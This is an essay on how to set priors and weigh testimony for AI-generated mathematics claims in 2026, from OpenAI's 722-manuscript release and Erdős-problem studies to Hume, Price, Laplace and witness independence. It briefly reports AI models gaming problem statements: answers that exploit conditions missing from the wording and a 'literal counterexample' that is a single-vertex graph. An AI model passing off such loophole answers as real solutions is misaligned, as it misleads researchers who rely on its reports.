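If a stranger in early 2026 posted a proof that one AI system had written and another had checked, a sensible starting probability that it solved the intended problem was about 6.5%, or between 4% and 11% allowing for the sample size. If the stranger also said that the solution was new, about 2% would be a better starting point.

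The ratio 13/700 is not the answer to any of these questions. *From Solvers to Research* (2026) explains that the ratio is not a proof-success rate, because its numerator mixes new solutions with old ones that the search found. Its denominator is also doubtful, since it relies on the website's labels and nobody had separately established that all 700 problems were open.

A later experiment shows even more clearly why attempts and answers need separate rates. In August 2026, Khaitan, Ortega and colleagues asked ChatGPT 5.6 Sol Ultra to choose 100 unsolved conjectures in geometric analysis, 50 obscure and 50 moderately well known (*Does a Frontier Large Language Model Know What It Can Solve?*). It was to pick only conjectures it thought it had at least an even chance of settling. The model gave a probability for each and then spent up to three weeks on the list, using web search, computation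 and parallel copies of itself as reviewers.

Eight of the 100 problems had already been settled, and five had no clear or faithful statement. The model solved nine of the remaining 87, or 10%. Its stated probabilities averaged 62%. If those had been accurate, it would have solved about 54.

The model's forecasts were still somewhat informative. It solved three of the eight problems to which it had given a probability of 80–89%, and three of the 61 to which it had given less than 70%. So a higher forecast is a reason to look at one problem before another, but a reader should not use the forecast itself as a prior.

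A different count from the same experiment is more useful for judging an announcement. The model offered answers to 11 problems that were open when it made its forecasts. Nine were real solutions, and the other two exploited conditions missing from the researchers' wording. Nine out of 11 is 82%, compared with 6.5% for Aletheia's graded answers eight months earlier. The gap has several causes, including differences in the models and the field of mathematics. Another important cause is probably that Khaitan and colleagues counted an answer only after a separate copy of the model had checked it. They later produced Lean proofs of the results as well. A claim that has passed such checks should therefore start with a higher probability than raw output.

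Some published percentages are unsuitable as base rates because they count claimed successes rather than confirmed ones. In *The Gold Rush in AI4Math*, Jin, Ke and Sui (2026) examined 32,944 mathematics papers posted between March and August 2026. Among papers that disclosed a substantive use of AI, they found 717 records of named open problems. A language model labelled 510 of these records (71%) as fully resolved, based on the papers' own descriptions of their results. A reader who used 71% as the prior for the next such paper would be assuming that all the earlier claims were true, when their truth is in question.

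### OpenAI's release of October 2026

The largest single set of claims so far came on October 6, 2026, when OpenAI published 722 manuscripts on 372 problems or groups of related problems. The company had given an internal model about 4,000 problems, according to TechSpot's *OpenAI publishes 722 AI-generated math papers as researchers challenge its closed model* (2026). So about 9% of the problems led to a manuscript that OpenAI thought worth publishing.

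The share that the model fully solved must be smaller, because some of the results are partial. The release reported advances related to three of the five Millennium Prize Problems then unsolved, but TechSpot cautions that this does not mean all three were solved. *What the Machine Invented* (2026), a map of the release, includes a zero-free region that begins at real part 7/8, whereas the Riemann hypothesis would require it to begin at 1/2.

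On October 7, OpenAI withdrew three manuscripts a day after releasing them, as Retraction Watch's *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts* (2026) reports. A sign error invalidated an argument in one of them and a construction that the other two relied on. By October 8 the company had also revised more than a dozen others, according to Signal Desk's *‘Pure insanity’* (2026), which summarizes a report by The Verge.

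#### How much of it was in Lean

Accounts of how much OpenAI had formalized, or written as Lean proofs, differ mainly in what they count. OpenAI's announcement, *Sharing AI progress in mathematics*, gave no number but said the company was sharing formalizations of "many of the proofs" and would add more. Signal Desk gives 300 main results out of 719 manuscripts, or about 42%. The 719 are presumably the original 722 minus the three withdrawn.

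OpenAI's 300 formalized results cover at most 81% of the 372 problems, since several may concern the same problem. The figure also needs a date, because OpenAI planned to keep adding Lean files. A Lean file may also prove something slightly different from its manuscript. *LeanReviewBench* (Qiu, Shen and colleagues, 2026) found one case where the file left out a condition.

#### Why three in 722 is only a lower bound

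Three withdrawals out of 722 is 0.4%, which would be an excellent record if specialists had read all the papers. But they had had one day. The share of papers withdrawn depends on three quantities:

share withdrawn = error rate × share of papers examined × share of errors caught

Suppose readers examined 5% of the manuscripts on the first day, or about 36, and caught half of the fatal errors in them. Three withdrawals would then imply an error rate of about 17%. If they had examined half of the manuscripts instead, the same three withdrawals would imply a rate of 1.7%. Nobody outside the company knows which is closer, so the first day's count establishes little more than a minimum. The three withdrawals also came from one mistake, so they are weaker evidence about how often the model goes wrong than three separate mistakes would be.

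A better estimate uses only papers that somebody has examined. Ideally, specialists would read a random sample of the manuscripts in full and report the sound ones as well as the faulty ones. If they found fatal errors in two out of 40, the estimated error rate would be 5%, with a plausible range from about 1% to 17%. If they found none, the rate could still plausibly be as high as 7%. Without random selection and full reporting, the estimate could be too low, because readers may start with the famous problems, where OpenAI had most reason to be careful, or too high, because people who find an error are more likely to post about it than people who find nothing.

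*Notes on Generative AI for Mathematical Research* (2026) provides the only later count. It reports that a checking tool found a nontrivial mistake in each of eleven OpenAI preprints, and that the main conclusions survived revision. It isn't clear that all eleven belonged to the October release. "Error rate" needs a definition here, because all eleven papers had a real mistake but none had a false main conclusion. The sample is also too small to show that false main conclusions are rare. If 24% of such papers had one, a sample of eleven would still contain none of them about one time in twenty.

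I would therefore use separate priors for different parts of the release. If 1% of the 300 formalized results and 10% of the other 419 manuscripts were wrong (both rates are invented), the overall error rate would be about 6%. That would be too high for a result with a Lean proof and too low for one without.

These rates measure only correctness. A theorem that somebody had already proved would not trigger a withdrawal, and *What the Machine Invented* lists "rediscovery without citation" among the patterns it finds across the release. The prior for "correct and new" should therefore be lower than the prior for "correct".

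### How priors go out of date

A base rate describes the systems and people that produced it, and in AI mathematics both have changed within months. The table lists the four counts for which the number of attempts is known.

| Date of the run or announcement | Problems | Outcome | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| December 2025 | 700 Erdős problems listed as open | 4 new solutions | 0.6% |
| May 2026 | 353 open Erdős problems | 9 solved | 2.5% |
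| August 2026 | 87 conjectures that the model chose | 9 solved | 10% |
| October 2026 | About 4,000 problems | 372 with full or partial results | 9% |

The rising shares are not directly comparable, because the problems differ. According to Quanta Magazine, people had already written the 353 problems in the May study in formal logic. The model in the August study picked its own problems, and OpenAI's October figure includes partial results. But the best results also became harder. In October 2025, finding an old solution in the literature was news. By July 2026, Alpöge and Claude had produced a counterexample to the Jacobian conjecture in dimension three, as Jin and colleagues mention. The Navier–Stokes result followed in September and the Riemann hypothesis in November.

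A system's failures can go out of date even faster than its successes. In August 2026, Anthropic reported that Claude had tried to prove the Riemann hypothesis and failed. A reader that month could reasonably have given a low probability to a proof by Claude. But the timeline in Alpöge's note begins on October 6, and the proof was finished by November 16.

One way to discount old cases is to give them a half-life. Suppose a case loses half its weight every four months, so a claim from a year ago counts as one-eighth of a new one. Now imagine a source that made ten claims a year ago, two of them right, and ten this month, eight of them right. The plain base rate is 10 out of 20, or 50%. With the discount, the old claims count as 1.25 cases with 0.25 successes, and the base rate is 8.25 out of 11.25, or 73%. The choice of half-life is a matter of judgment, so a reader should try two or three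 to see whether the answer depends on it.

How much to discount past failures should also depend on why those claims failed. If a model couldn't follow a long argument, its successor may well be able to. But Kevin Weil's post about ten Erdős problems failed because a person misunderstood what "open" meant on a website, and a stronger model doesn't prevent that kind of mistake. Past failures of wording, credit and novelty should therefore keep most of their weight in the starting probability.

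Better models don't necessarily raise the base rate for every class of claim, because they also make claims easier to produce. OpenAI's average result in October took computing power equivalent to roughly three hours of ChatGPT Pro. Jin and colleagues found that the share of new mathematics papers disclosing a substantive use of AI rose from 1.4% in March 2026 to 14% in August. If many of the people newly making claims can't check them, the share of correct claims from ordinary users could fall even as the models improve. The quality of AI systems' software bug reports has also changed, so an old prior is no more reliable for those.

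### Whether the successes are a fair sample

A skeptic may reply that this record of progress consists largely of successes that the laboratories chose to publish. OpenAI described its August results as "a selection of ten". *OpenAI's Unreleased Model Astra Solves Ten Major Open Mathematics Problems*, by thezvi, quotes Noam Brown of OpenAI confirming that the company had tried other major problems without success. If the failures stay private, the public record will make the system look better than it is.

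Laboratories select which results to announce, so ten solved problems are not good evidence that the model would probably solve an eleventh. This selection matters less for the prior of an announced claim, because the new announcement has gone through the same selection as the old ones. Suppose a laboratory tries 4,000 problems and announces 372 results, of which 360 are correct. The model solved 9% of the problems, but the relevant figure for someone reading the next announcement is the 97% of announcements that were true. Selection becomes a danger when the laboratory picks answers that merely look correct. Many attempts then give wrong proofs many chances to get through, which lowers the precision, the share of announced results that are correct.

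The record also no longer depends entirely on what laboratories choose to reveal. Outside mathematicians chose the First Proof problems, and both the 700-problem study and the geometric analysis study reported their failures. *Beyond Selected Breakthroughs* (2026) tests language models on randomly sampled conjectures. Random sampling removes one kind of bias, but somebody still has to judge the answers. In one case the model gave a single-vertex graph as a "literal counterexample", and some other counterexamples came with a note that they refuted the conjecture exactly as stated.

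Failures can also disappear from a record because people delete their posts. OpenAI's researchers deleted most of their posts about the ten Erdős problems, so a reference class built from posts still online would miss one of the best-known false alarms. Writing claims down when they appear and returning to them later makes the record more reliable.

### Why the prior should never be zero

If the prior odds are zero, the posterior odds are also zero, whatever the likelihood ratio. A reader who gave Alpöge's proof of the Riemann hypothesis a probability of exactly zero, because every earlier proof had failed, could not have raised that probability however many checks the proof passed. By November 22, Lean's own checker and four independently written ones had accepted it. Maier reports that Andrew Sutherland told Scientific American the chance "anything is fishy here is approximately zero".

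Laplace's rule avoids a starting probability of zero, which is especially tempting when the record is short. After the false alarm over Erdős Problem 333 at Christmas 2025, Kevin Barreto wrote that he had now "fallen for this twice", meaning that he had twice presented a solution as new when the problem had already been solved. For no successes in two attempts, the rule gives 25%, which was a reasonable starting probability. By January 4 he and Liam Price had a solution to Problem 728, and this time nobody could find an earlier one.

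A very small prior can also be overconfident. Suppose that one reference class gives a probability of one in a million and another gives one in 100, and that the reader is 90% sure the first class is the right one. The overall probability is 0.9 × 0.000001 + 0.1 × 0.01, or about one in 1,000. Nearly all of it comes from the 10% chance that the second class is the right one. For most discovery claims, doubt about the reference class keeps the prior well above one in a million.

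## How much a report can raise an improbable claim

Once a reader has a starting probability, the first new evidence is usually *testimony*, meaning a report that a person, company or AI system offers as true and that the reader has not checked. Philosophers have long disagreed about whether testimony alone can establish something very improbable. David Hume gave the most famous answer in his 1748 chapter "Of Miracles". He had religious miracles in mind, but his argument applies to any report that conflicts with everything the hearer has experienced. In *Hume's Abject Failure*, Earman fiercely attacks the argument and reprints Hume's chapter with the main early replies.

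### Hume's maxim and Price's reply

According to Hume, people trust both the laws of nature and witnesses because of experience, having found that reports of a certain kind usually turn out true. When a witness reports a miracle, the two bodies of experience conflict, and a wise person weighs them. Hume concludes that no testimony establishes a miracle unless "its falsehood would be more miraculous, than the fact" it reports. If somebody told him that a dead man had come back to life, he would ask whether that was more probable than the speaker lying or being mistaken.

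Richard Price, who had arranged for Thomas Bayes's essay on probability to be published after Bayes died, answered Hume in 1767 that people rightly accept reports of improbable events all the time. He imagined a newspaper that is right two times in three and prints nine unusual stories, such as the birth of triplets or a death by lightning. Each event is less probable than a mistake in the newspaper, so a follower of Hume's maxim would reject all nine stories, even though six would be true. Price thought a lottery made the point even more strongly, because an ordinary report of the draw convinces everybody despite the enormous odds against any particular result. He concluded that "improbabilities as such do not lessen the capacity of testimony to report truth."

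Price went too far, as one of his own examples shows. A witness who is right nine times in ten reports that somebody has drawn a black ball from a heap of 99 white balls and one black one. Price held that the odds were still nine to one in favor of the report. But 1,000 such draws would produce about 10 black balls and 990 white ones. The witness would call 9 of the black balls and 99 of the white ones black, so only 9 of the 108 reports of a black ball, or about 8%, would be right.

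In 1814 Laplace explained why the same witness can be credible about a lottery number but not about a ball of a rare color. If a witness who is right nine times in ten reports that number 79 was drawn from an urn of 1,000 numbers, the probability that the report is true is 90%. If the same witness reports that a white ball was drawn from an urn of 999 black balls and one white ball, the probability is 9/1,008, or less than 1%. The probabilities differ because a witness who is wrong about the number has 999 false numbers to choose from and would rarely pick 79, while a witness who is wrong about a black ball can only say "white".

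### The winning ticket and the yes-or-no question

The difference becomes clearer with larger numbers and the odds form of Bayes' rule. Suppose, for illustration, that a source is right 99% of the time and reports that ticket 79 won a fair lottery with a million tickets. The prior odds are 1 to 999,999. If ticket 79 did win, the source names it with probability 0.99. If another ticket won, the source makes a mistake with probability 0.01, and the mistake could name any of 999,999 tickets. The likelihood ratio is therefore

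0.99 ÷ (0.01 / 999,999) = 99 × 999,999, or about 99 million.

The posterior odds are 99 to 1, so the report is 99% credible. The number of tickets does not affect these odds, because a larger lottery makes the result and a false report of that result less probable by the same factor.

Suppose that the same source answers yes to a yes-or-no question about an event with a prior probability of one in a million. If the event did not happen, the source says yes with probability 0.01, because yes is then the only wrong answer. The likelihood ratio is 0.99/0.01, or 99. The posterior odds are 99 to 999,999, a probability of about 1 in 10,000.

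Most real reports fall somewhere between these cases. What matters is the share of the source's errors that would take the form of this particular report. If r is the source's accuracy and s is that share, then

likelihood ratio = r / ((1 − r) × s)

For a source with 99% accuracy and a claim with a prior of one in a million, the results are:

| Share of errors that would take this form | Likelihood ratio | Probability after the report |
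|---|---|---|
| 1 in 999,999 (fair lottery) | 99 million | 99% |
| 1 in 1,000 | 99,000 | 9% |
| 1 in 10 | 990 | 0.1% |
| All of them (yes-or-no question) | 99 | 0.01% |

Even in a lottery, then, a report loses nearly all its force if one in ten mistaken reports would name the same ticket. In Laplace's example, a witness reports that number 79 was drawn from an urn of 1,000. If the witness has a stake in 79 and would name it in one false report in nine, the probability that it was drawn falls from 90% to 7.5%.

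### What Hume's maxim could mean

Hume did not use probability notation, and later readers have translated his maxim in several ways. Millican, in *Earman on Hume on Miracles*, disagrees with Earman about which translation Hume intended. We can compare the translations using the ticket and the yes-or-no question, because a sound rule should accept the report about the ticket and reject the report about the question. In the table, M is the event and t is the report.

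| Condition for believing the report | Ticket | Yes-or-no question |
|---|---|---|
| P(M) is greater than P(not-M given t) | Reject | Reject |
| P(M) is greater than the source's usual error rate | Reject | Reject |
| P(M) is greater than P(t given not-M) | Accept | Reject |
| P(M given t) is greater than P(not-M given t) | Accept | Reject |

Price seems to have understood Hume as comparing the event's prior probability with the probability that the report is false, and the lottery example refutes that rule. Earman thinks the maxim should compare the probabilities of truth and falsehood after the report. This gives the right answer in both cases, but only because it is the tautology that testimony makes an event credible if it makes the event more likely than not. George Campbell, a critic of Hume, made the same complaint in 1762, calling the maxim "a most certain truth, though at the same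 time the least significant."

Millican replies that Earman has overlooked Hume's phrase "of such a kind", which Hume applied to testimony. The phrase suggests that Hume was comparing the typical error rate of that kind of testimony with the improbability of the event. Let m be the prior probability of the event and f the error rate. A true report of the event then has probability m(1 − f), and a false one has probability (1 − m)f. The true report is more probable exactly when f is smaller than m.

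A medical example from Millican shows that this rule is not trivial. A genetic condition affects one person in a million, and a test for it is right 99.9% of the time. Someone who tests positive has only a 1 in 1,002 chance of having the condition, because the test's error rate of one in a thousand is far greater than one in a million. Many people would still be alarmed by the result. Owen (1987), in *Hume versus Price on miracles and prior probabilities*, likewise sees the quarrel as an early version of the debate over the base-rate fallacy, the mistake of ignoring how common something is when judging evidence for it. Owen distinguishes the reliability of a witness, which is the probability that the witness reports an event if it happened, from the credibility of the testimony, which is the probability that the event happened if the witness reports it. Hume saw that a reliable witness can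 still give testimony that is not credible.

Millican admits that the rule fails for detailed reports. In 1967 the BBC announced that Foinavon, a 100-to-1 outsider, had won the Grand National after a pile-up at the 23rd fence. If one BBC announcement in 20 contained a mistake, a mistake would have been far more probable in advance than that particular race. But listeners were right to believe the report, since a mistaken announcer would have been very unlikely to give that particular story. Millican therefore proposes a revised maxim: the testimony must be of a kind that would be less probable, if the event had not happened, than the event itself. Earman's *Bayes, Hume, and Miracles* (1993) credits the mathematician Charles Babbage with suggesting this comparison in 1838.

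The revised maxim is inexact because it leaves out the probability that the witness would report a real event. But it is the most useful version for readers, because they can ask how probable the same announcement would be if its claim were false. Earman is right that Hume found no principle that prevents testimony from establishing an improbable event, though Millican and Owen rightly argue that Hume identified a common mistake. People still make it when they hear that a source is "99% accurate".

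### Answers that a reader can check, and the word "proved"

Discovery claims by AI systems include both kinds of report. Suppose a model reports that 8,051 = 83 × 97. A mistaken model could have named many other pairs, so the report resembles the announcement of a winning lottery ticket. More importantly, anyone can check the claim by multiplying 83 by 97, and then the model's reliability no longer matters. The same is true for much larger numbers, whose factors are hard to find but easy to multiply.

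An explicit counterexample can be almost as easy to check. The Jacobian conjecture, to which Alpöge and Claude found a counterexample, is that polynomial maps satisfying a certain condition can always be reversed. A reader with a computer algebra program can test a proposed counterexample by checking that the map satisfies the condition and sends two different points to the same place.

"The conjecture is proved" is a different kind of report, because everyone who has a mistaken proof says the same thing. The announcement alone is no stronger evidence than an answer to a yes-or-no question. Added details don't necessarily help. A false proof can have 40 pages of formulas and a clever name for its method, and the hearer has no reason to expect those particular details from a correct proof.

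A good way to test a claim is to check a consequence that a mistaken source would probably get wrong. If someone claims to have proved a general formula, for example, a reader can compare its results with small cases that are easy to calculate by hand. A match does not prove the whole formula, but it is better evidence than another assurance that the proof is complete.

McGrew (2025), in *Low Prior Probability and Witness Reliability*, distinguishes events that are improbable because the report is specific from events that are improbable by type. If a man says he met a neighbor named June walking a collie named Daisy, that exact meeting was improbable, but so was every other meeting he might have described in as much detail, so its improbability is no reason to doubt him. If he says June was walking an elephant, the hearer should doubt him, because that event is much less probable than the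 alternatives.

McGrew also shows that a report can make its source less credible and its content more credible at the same time. In her example, a witness who is right 75% of the time says ticket 1 won a 100-ticket lottery. A second, equally reliable witness then says ticket 2 won. After hearing the first witness, the listener gives ticket 2 a probability of 1 in 396. The second report raises this to about 43%, which is also the new probability that the second witness is right, down from 75%. Similarly, if a careful laboratory announces something very improbable, a reader can reasonably trust the laboratory a little less than before and still give the claim much more credence.

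### Witnesses with something to gain

Price recognized two causes of false testimony, the intention to deceive and the danger of being deceived. He limited his claim that improbability does not weaken testimony to witnesses with no motive to deceive, and he conceded that marvelous events tempt people to deceive. Earman thinks this concession gives Hume much of what he needs. A religious enthusiast who saw a miracle would almost certainly report it, but may also report one that never happened. If the chance of such a false report is well above the prior probability of the miracle, the report will not make the miracle credible.

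McGrew gives the example of a witness with mixed motives. A woman announces the winner of a lottery with 100 tickets, and her brother, who holds ticket 1, has threatened her. She names the winner correctly 85% of the time if ticket 1 wins and 75% otherwise. When another ticket wins and she misreports it, she names her brother's ticket 40% of the time. If she announces that her brother won, the probability that she is right is only about 8%, compared with about 83% if she names any other ticket.

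A company announcing its own AI system's discovery is in a similar position. It has scruples and a reputation to protect, but it is more likely to mistakenly report a success than a failure. So when Anthropic reported in August 2026, three months before Alpöge's proof, that Claude had failed to prove the Riemann hypothesis, readers had good reason to accept this on the company's word alone, whereas an announcement of a proof needed more support. This is true even if nobody lies, because people who hope for a result may check it less carefully.

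A report also becomes less credible with each retelling. Laplace calculated this for facts that have almost no probability of their own, such as the drawing of a particular number from an enormous urn. Suppose an AI system, a press officer and a journalist each pass on a specific result accurately 95% of the time. The version in the newspaper is then about 86% credible. A reader who goes back to the original proof or data avoids this loss of credibility.

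### Henry's tall tales

The philosopher Robert Fogelin defended Hume in 2003 with the story of Henry, who tells his dinner companions about chance meetings with famous people. Henry says he ran into Woody Allen in a bookshop, got stuck in an elevator with Cindy Crawford and met Osama bin Laden at a disco in Beirut. Any one of these stories might be true. As the list grows, the listeners stop believing Henry and eventually reject every story for which they have only his word. Fogelin calls this the "reverse method", in which the improbability of the report counts against the witness. He concludes that extreme improbability, whatever its source, is enough to dismiss testimony.

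McGrew replies in *Tall Tales and Testimony to the Miraculous* that Henry loses credibility because he tells several independent stories. She gives each meeting a prior probability of 1%, and the same to Henry's being an extravagant liar. She assumes that he tells the story of a meeting with probability 0.8 if it happened or if he is a liar.

| Stories Henry has told | Probability of each meeting | Probability that he is a liar |
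|---|---|---|
| 1 | Just over 50% | Just over 50% |
| 2 | About 2% | About 99% |
| 3 | Just over 1% | About 99.99% |

Every story Henry tells adds support to the hypothesis that he is a liar, but supports only the one meeting it describes. This accumulation doesn't occur with a single report, however improbable its content. McGrew's objection seems decisive against Fogelin's general conclusion, though Fogelin's method remains sensible for a source that keeps making unrelated and unverified claims.

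Henry's meetings are independent of one another, but an AI company's hundreds of new theorems may all have the same explanation, which is that its model has become much better at mathematics. Suppose a reader initially gives a 1% probability to such a breakthrough and 1% to a lapse in the company's checking, and thinks that either would produce the same announcements. More announcements will not help the reader decide between these explanations, but checking a few of the theorems will, and the result will also be evidence about the unchecked ones.

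### How many witnesses are enough

If one report is too weak, several may be enough. An anonymous 1699 paper in the *Philosophical Transactions* of the Royal Society tried to calculate how much they add. If one reporter provides five-sixths of certainty, it argued, a second removes five-sixths of the remaining doubt, leaving 1/36, and a third leaves 1/216. This method ignores the prior probability and gives absurd results. For example, ten reporters who each provide half of certainty would leave a doubt of only 1/1,024. But if a question starts at even odds and each reporter leaves it there, the ten have provided no evidence.

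Babbage considered an event that had failed to happen in a trillion earlier cases and used the rule of succession to give it a prior probability of about one in a trillion. He then assumed independent witnesses who tell ten truths for every falsehood. If 13 of them report the event, it probably happened. Babbage calculated that 25 would satisfy even the strictest version of Hume's maxim, which requires the chance that the witnesses are wrong to be smaller than the event's prior probability.

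Earman adds that the witnesses don't have to be right more often than wrong. They only have to be more likely to affirm the event if it happened than if it did not. Suppose each witness says yes 66% of the time when the event happened and 60% of the time when it did not. These are poor witnesses, with a likelihood ratio of only 1.1. If 145 of them independently say yes, an event with a prior probability of one in a million becomes slightly more likely than not.

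All these results depend on independence. For the yes-or-no event with a prior of one in a million, independent witnesses with a likelihood ratio of 99 give posterior odds of 99ⁿ to 999,999 if n of them agree. Now add a 1-in-1,000 chance that all the witnesses err together, for example because they relied on the same faulty document and would affirm the event whether or not it happened. If the event did not happen, the probability that all n affirm it is

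0.001 + 0.999 × 0.01ⁿ

The probability of receiving the report if the event did not happen can never fall below 0.001, so the likelihood ratio cannot exceed 1,000. The report can therefore raise the probability of a one-in-a-million event to at most about 0.1%.

| Witnesses who agree | All independent | With a 1-in-1,000 shared fault |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.0099% | 0.0090% |
| 2 | 0.97% | 0.089% |
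| 3 | 49% | 0.097% |
| 4 | 99% | 0.096% |
| 100 | Almost 100% | 0.037% |

Three independent witnesses bring the event to about even odds, and four bring it to 99%. If they may share the fault, no number of witnesses can bring it near even odds. To reach 99%, the chance of a shared fault would have to be below about one in 99 million. This limit matters much less for a claim that starts out more probable. With a prior of 1 in 100, the same witnesses could raise the probability to about 91%.

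The best way past the ceiling is to find witnesses whose faults have different causes. Suppose several groups of four witnesses all report the event, and each group has a separate 1-in-1,000 chance of a shared fault. The event's probability is 0.1% with one group, 48% with two, and 99.9% with three. If twelve witnesses all shared a single 1-in-1,000 chance of a fault, their reports would leave the probability below 0.1%. Copies of the same AI model are likely to share faults, while proof checkers that different people wrote separately are less likely to.

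Earman does not believe stories of alien abduction, despite their many witnesses. The supposed victims draw similar pictures of their captors, which he takes as a sign that they have been watching the same television programs. Hume treated agreement similarly. He was willing to believe in eight days of darkness all over the earth in 1600 if writers in every language and travelers from every country agreed. But he would suspect a deception if all of Queen Elizabeth's doctors and courtiers reported that she had died and returned to the throne a month later. Millican points out that a hearer can multiply witnesses' likelihood ratios only if the witnesses are known to be independent. Employees of one company who report a breakthrough may not meet that standard, just as followers of one religion who report a miracle rarely do.

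Agreement on a detail is stronger evidence than agreement on a yes-or-no answer. Laplace imagined two witnesses, right 90% and 70% of the time, who both say that number 2 came out of an urn. If the urn held only two numbers, the probability that they are right is 21/22. If it held 100, the probability is 2,079/2,080, because two mistaken witnesses would seldom choose the same false number. *Relative plausibility versus probabilism* (2026) makes the same point about court cases, where two witnesses who independently tell the same unusual story reinforce each other. Two unrelated AI systems that calculate the same unexpected constant also provide better evidence than two that only declare a proof correct. This does not hold if both systems learned the same wrong constant from the same paper.

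### Evidence that is too good to be true

The table above also shows that when witnesses may share a fault, 100 who agree are less convincing than three. Even if the event happened, each witness has a 1% chance of getting it wrong, so 100 independent witnesses would all be right only 37% of the time. Perfect agreement therefore begins to suggest that something has made them all say the same thing.

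*Too good to be true* (Gunn, Chapeau-Blondeau and colleagues, 2016) studies this effect with several examples. In one, archaeologists want to know whether a Roman pot came from Britain or Italy, which are initially equally likely. A laboratory test for a trace element found in British clay is wrong 30% of the time. However, 1% of pots come from workshops that added the element during manufacture, and these test positive 90% of the time whatever their origin. Five positive tests make a British origin about 95% probable. Each further positive result then lowers the probability towards 50%, because it becomes increasingly likely that the pot came from one of these workshops.

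The same thing can happen when witnesses identify a suspect in a police line-up. Using error rates from experiments, Gunn and colleagues assume that a witness picks out a guilty suspect 52% of the time and an innocent one about 13% of the time. They add a 1% chance that the line-up is biased, in which case each witness picks the suspect 90% of the time, guilty or not. If guilt and innocence were equally likely before the line-up, no number of unanimous witnesses can make guilt 95% certain. Even if only one line-up in 10,000 is biased, ten unanimous witnesses are weaker evidence of guilt than three.

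The Sanhedrin, an ancient Jewish court, had a rule that fits this result. Twenty-three judges heard ordinary capital cases, and if they unanimously found the defendant guilty, he went free. According to the Talmud, this was because the court had to postpone sentence until the next day in the hope of finding new points for the defense. Gunn and colleagues calculate that, with the error rates of their line-up model, 23 unanimous witnesses would leave the probability of guilt barely above chance.

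Unanimity is suspicious only when some disagreement would be normal. A working proof checker accepts every correct proof, so several checkers should all agree if a proof is sound. A shared fault would still limit how much their agreement proves, but an additional acceptance would not count against the proof. Human referees, by contrast, usually object to something even in a good paper. If 20 reviewers, human or artificial, all praise a long and difficult proof without asking any questions, it would be sensible to check whether they read it.

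### "Extraordinary claims require extraordinary evidence"

The astronomer Carl Sagan popularized this slogan in 1979, though the idea is much older. Laplace wrote that more extraordinary events need stronger proofs, and Earman quotes a similar remark by Peter Annet, a critic of the Gospel miracles who wrote before Hume's essay appeared. In odds form the idea is simple:

required likelihood ratio = desired posterior odds ÷ prior odds

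A claim that starts at even odds needs a likelihood ratio of 99 to reach a probability of 99%. A claim that starts at 1% needs a ratio of 9,801, and one that starts at one in a million needs about 99 million. The slogan "extraordinary claims require extraordinary evidence" is correct if "extraordinary evidence" means a very large likelihood ratio.

People can easily misread Sagan's maxim that extraordinary claims require extraordinary evidence as a demand for evidence that looks unusual. Evidence with an enormous likelihood ratio may look ordinary, like a newspaper's report of a lottery draw or the multiplication of two numbers. Running a program to check a Lean proof is also routine, yet it helped the Lean and Mathlib communities certify Alpöge's November 2026 proof of the Riemann hypothesis within a day. McMahon argues in *Carl Sagan was wrong* that ordinary evidence is enough and that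 bizarre, counterintuitive results are normal in modern science. This is a useful correction as long as "ordinary" describes how the evidence looks, but evidence of ordinary strength will not make a one-in-a-million claim credible.

Deming objects that Sagan never defined "extraordinary". He adds that Marcello Truzzi, a skeptic who used a similar slogan before Sagan, defined it as "unexpected", which varies from one person to another, so scientists can use the slogan to dismiss ideas they dislike. Deming's example is the hypothesis that a comet or asteroid struck North America 12,900 years ago and cooled the climate. Its supporters had found glass and carbon spherules and unusual amounts of iridium in sediments of that age, but two critics called the hypothesis an extraordinary claim and warned that "spectacular stories" would use up the credibility of science. Whether or not the hypothesis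 is right, calling it extraordinary does not show how probable the spherules and iridium would be without an impact.

Sagan is not responsible for every use of his slogan. Deming notes that Sagan organized scientific meetings on unidentified flying objects and considered opposition to new ideas as great a problem as gullibility. The slogan is more useful when the person using it states the prior probability they assume and what evidence would be enough.

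Deming is right that science does not need a special type of evidence for extraordinary claims. But he defines extraordinary evidence as an extraordinarily large number of observations, and these may add little if they share a fault, as the hundred witnesses did. A single observation can also be enough if it would almost never occur when the claim is false.

### Testimony or an instrument reading?

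Hume and Price wrote about people, and philosophers disagree about whether an AI system can give testimony. *The Turk Is Mechanical, and Yet He Plays*, a thesis from Virginia Tech, points out that testimony usually requires an intention to communicate, which present AI systems probably lack. For practical questions, it suggests treating them as if they were human witnesses. Freiman (2023), in *Analysis of Beliefs Acquired from a Conversational AI*, argues that what people learn from these systems is neither testimony nor an instrument reading. Iizuka (2024), in *Taking It Not at Face Value*, proposes classifying the resulting beliefs by whether the user takes the output at face value.

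The arithmetic is the same for all of these views. Whether an output comes from a thermometer, a witness or a language model, a reader needs to know how probable it is if the claim is true and how probable it is if the claim is false. The classification mainly affects how the reader estimates those probabilities. Price thought a single conversation could convince us of someone's honesty, even if we had never tested their word, because a regard for truth is part of human nature. A reader can't safely assume this about a language model, and so has to rely mainly on its record on similar problems. In this respect, Hume's view that trust in reports comes from experience suits AI systems better than Price's.

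Five answers from one model to the same question are less independent than answers from five people. Repeating the question can reveal random errors but not consistent ones, just as rereading a thermometer won't reveal that it always reads two degrees too high. When a company announces its model's finding, the reader has to consider both the model's errors and the company's reasons for believing and publishing the result.

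## How false announcements arise

To estimate how likely an announcement would be if its claim were false, a reader can consider how a false claim could come to be announced. This seldom requires lying, because ordinary research with AI systems can produce false claims in several easier ways.

### Many attempts and one check

Laboratories now run a system on hundreds or thousands of problems and announce the answers that pass a check. Let p be the share of attempts that are right, c the share of right answers that the check passes, and f the false-pass rate. Out of N attempts, N × p × c right answers and N × (1 − p) × f wrong ones get through. N cancels, and the precision is

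precision = pc / (pc + (1 − p)f)

Suppose a laboratory makes 4,000 attempts, roughly the number of problems behind OpenAI's October 2026 release, and its check passes 95% of correct answers. That rate and the others in the table are invented.

| Share of attempts that are right | False-pass rate | Right answers that pass | Wrong answers that pass | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 1% | 380 | 36 | 91% |
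| 10% | 0.1% | 380 | about 4 | 99% |
| 1% | 1% | 38 | about 40 | 49% |
| 1% | 0.1% | 38 | about 4 | 91% |

A check that is good enough for easy problems can be too weak for hard ones. If the laboratory moves from problems that its system solves one time in ten to problems it solves one time in a hundred, the same check, with a 1% false-pass rate, produces announcements that are wrong about half the time. Passing more of the right answers hardly helps. Even if the check passed all 400 right answers in the first row, precision would rise by less than half a percentage point.

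Real false-pass rates can be far above 1%. In the Erdős study by Feng and colleagues, Aletheia's own checker held back 488 responses and passed 137 that were flawed. If all 488 were wrong, the checker passed 137 of 625 wrong answers, or 22%. If some of the 488 were right, the rate was higher.

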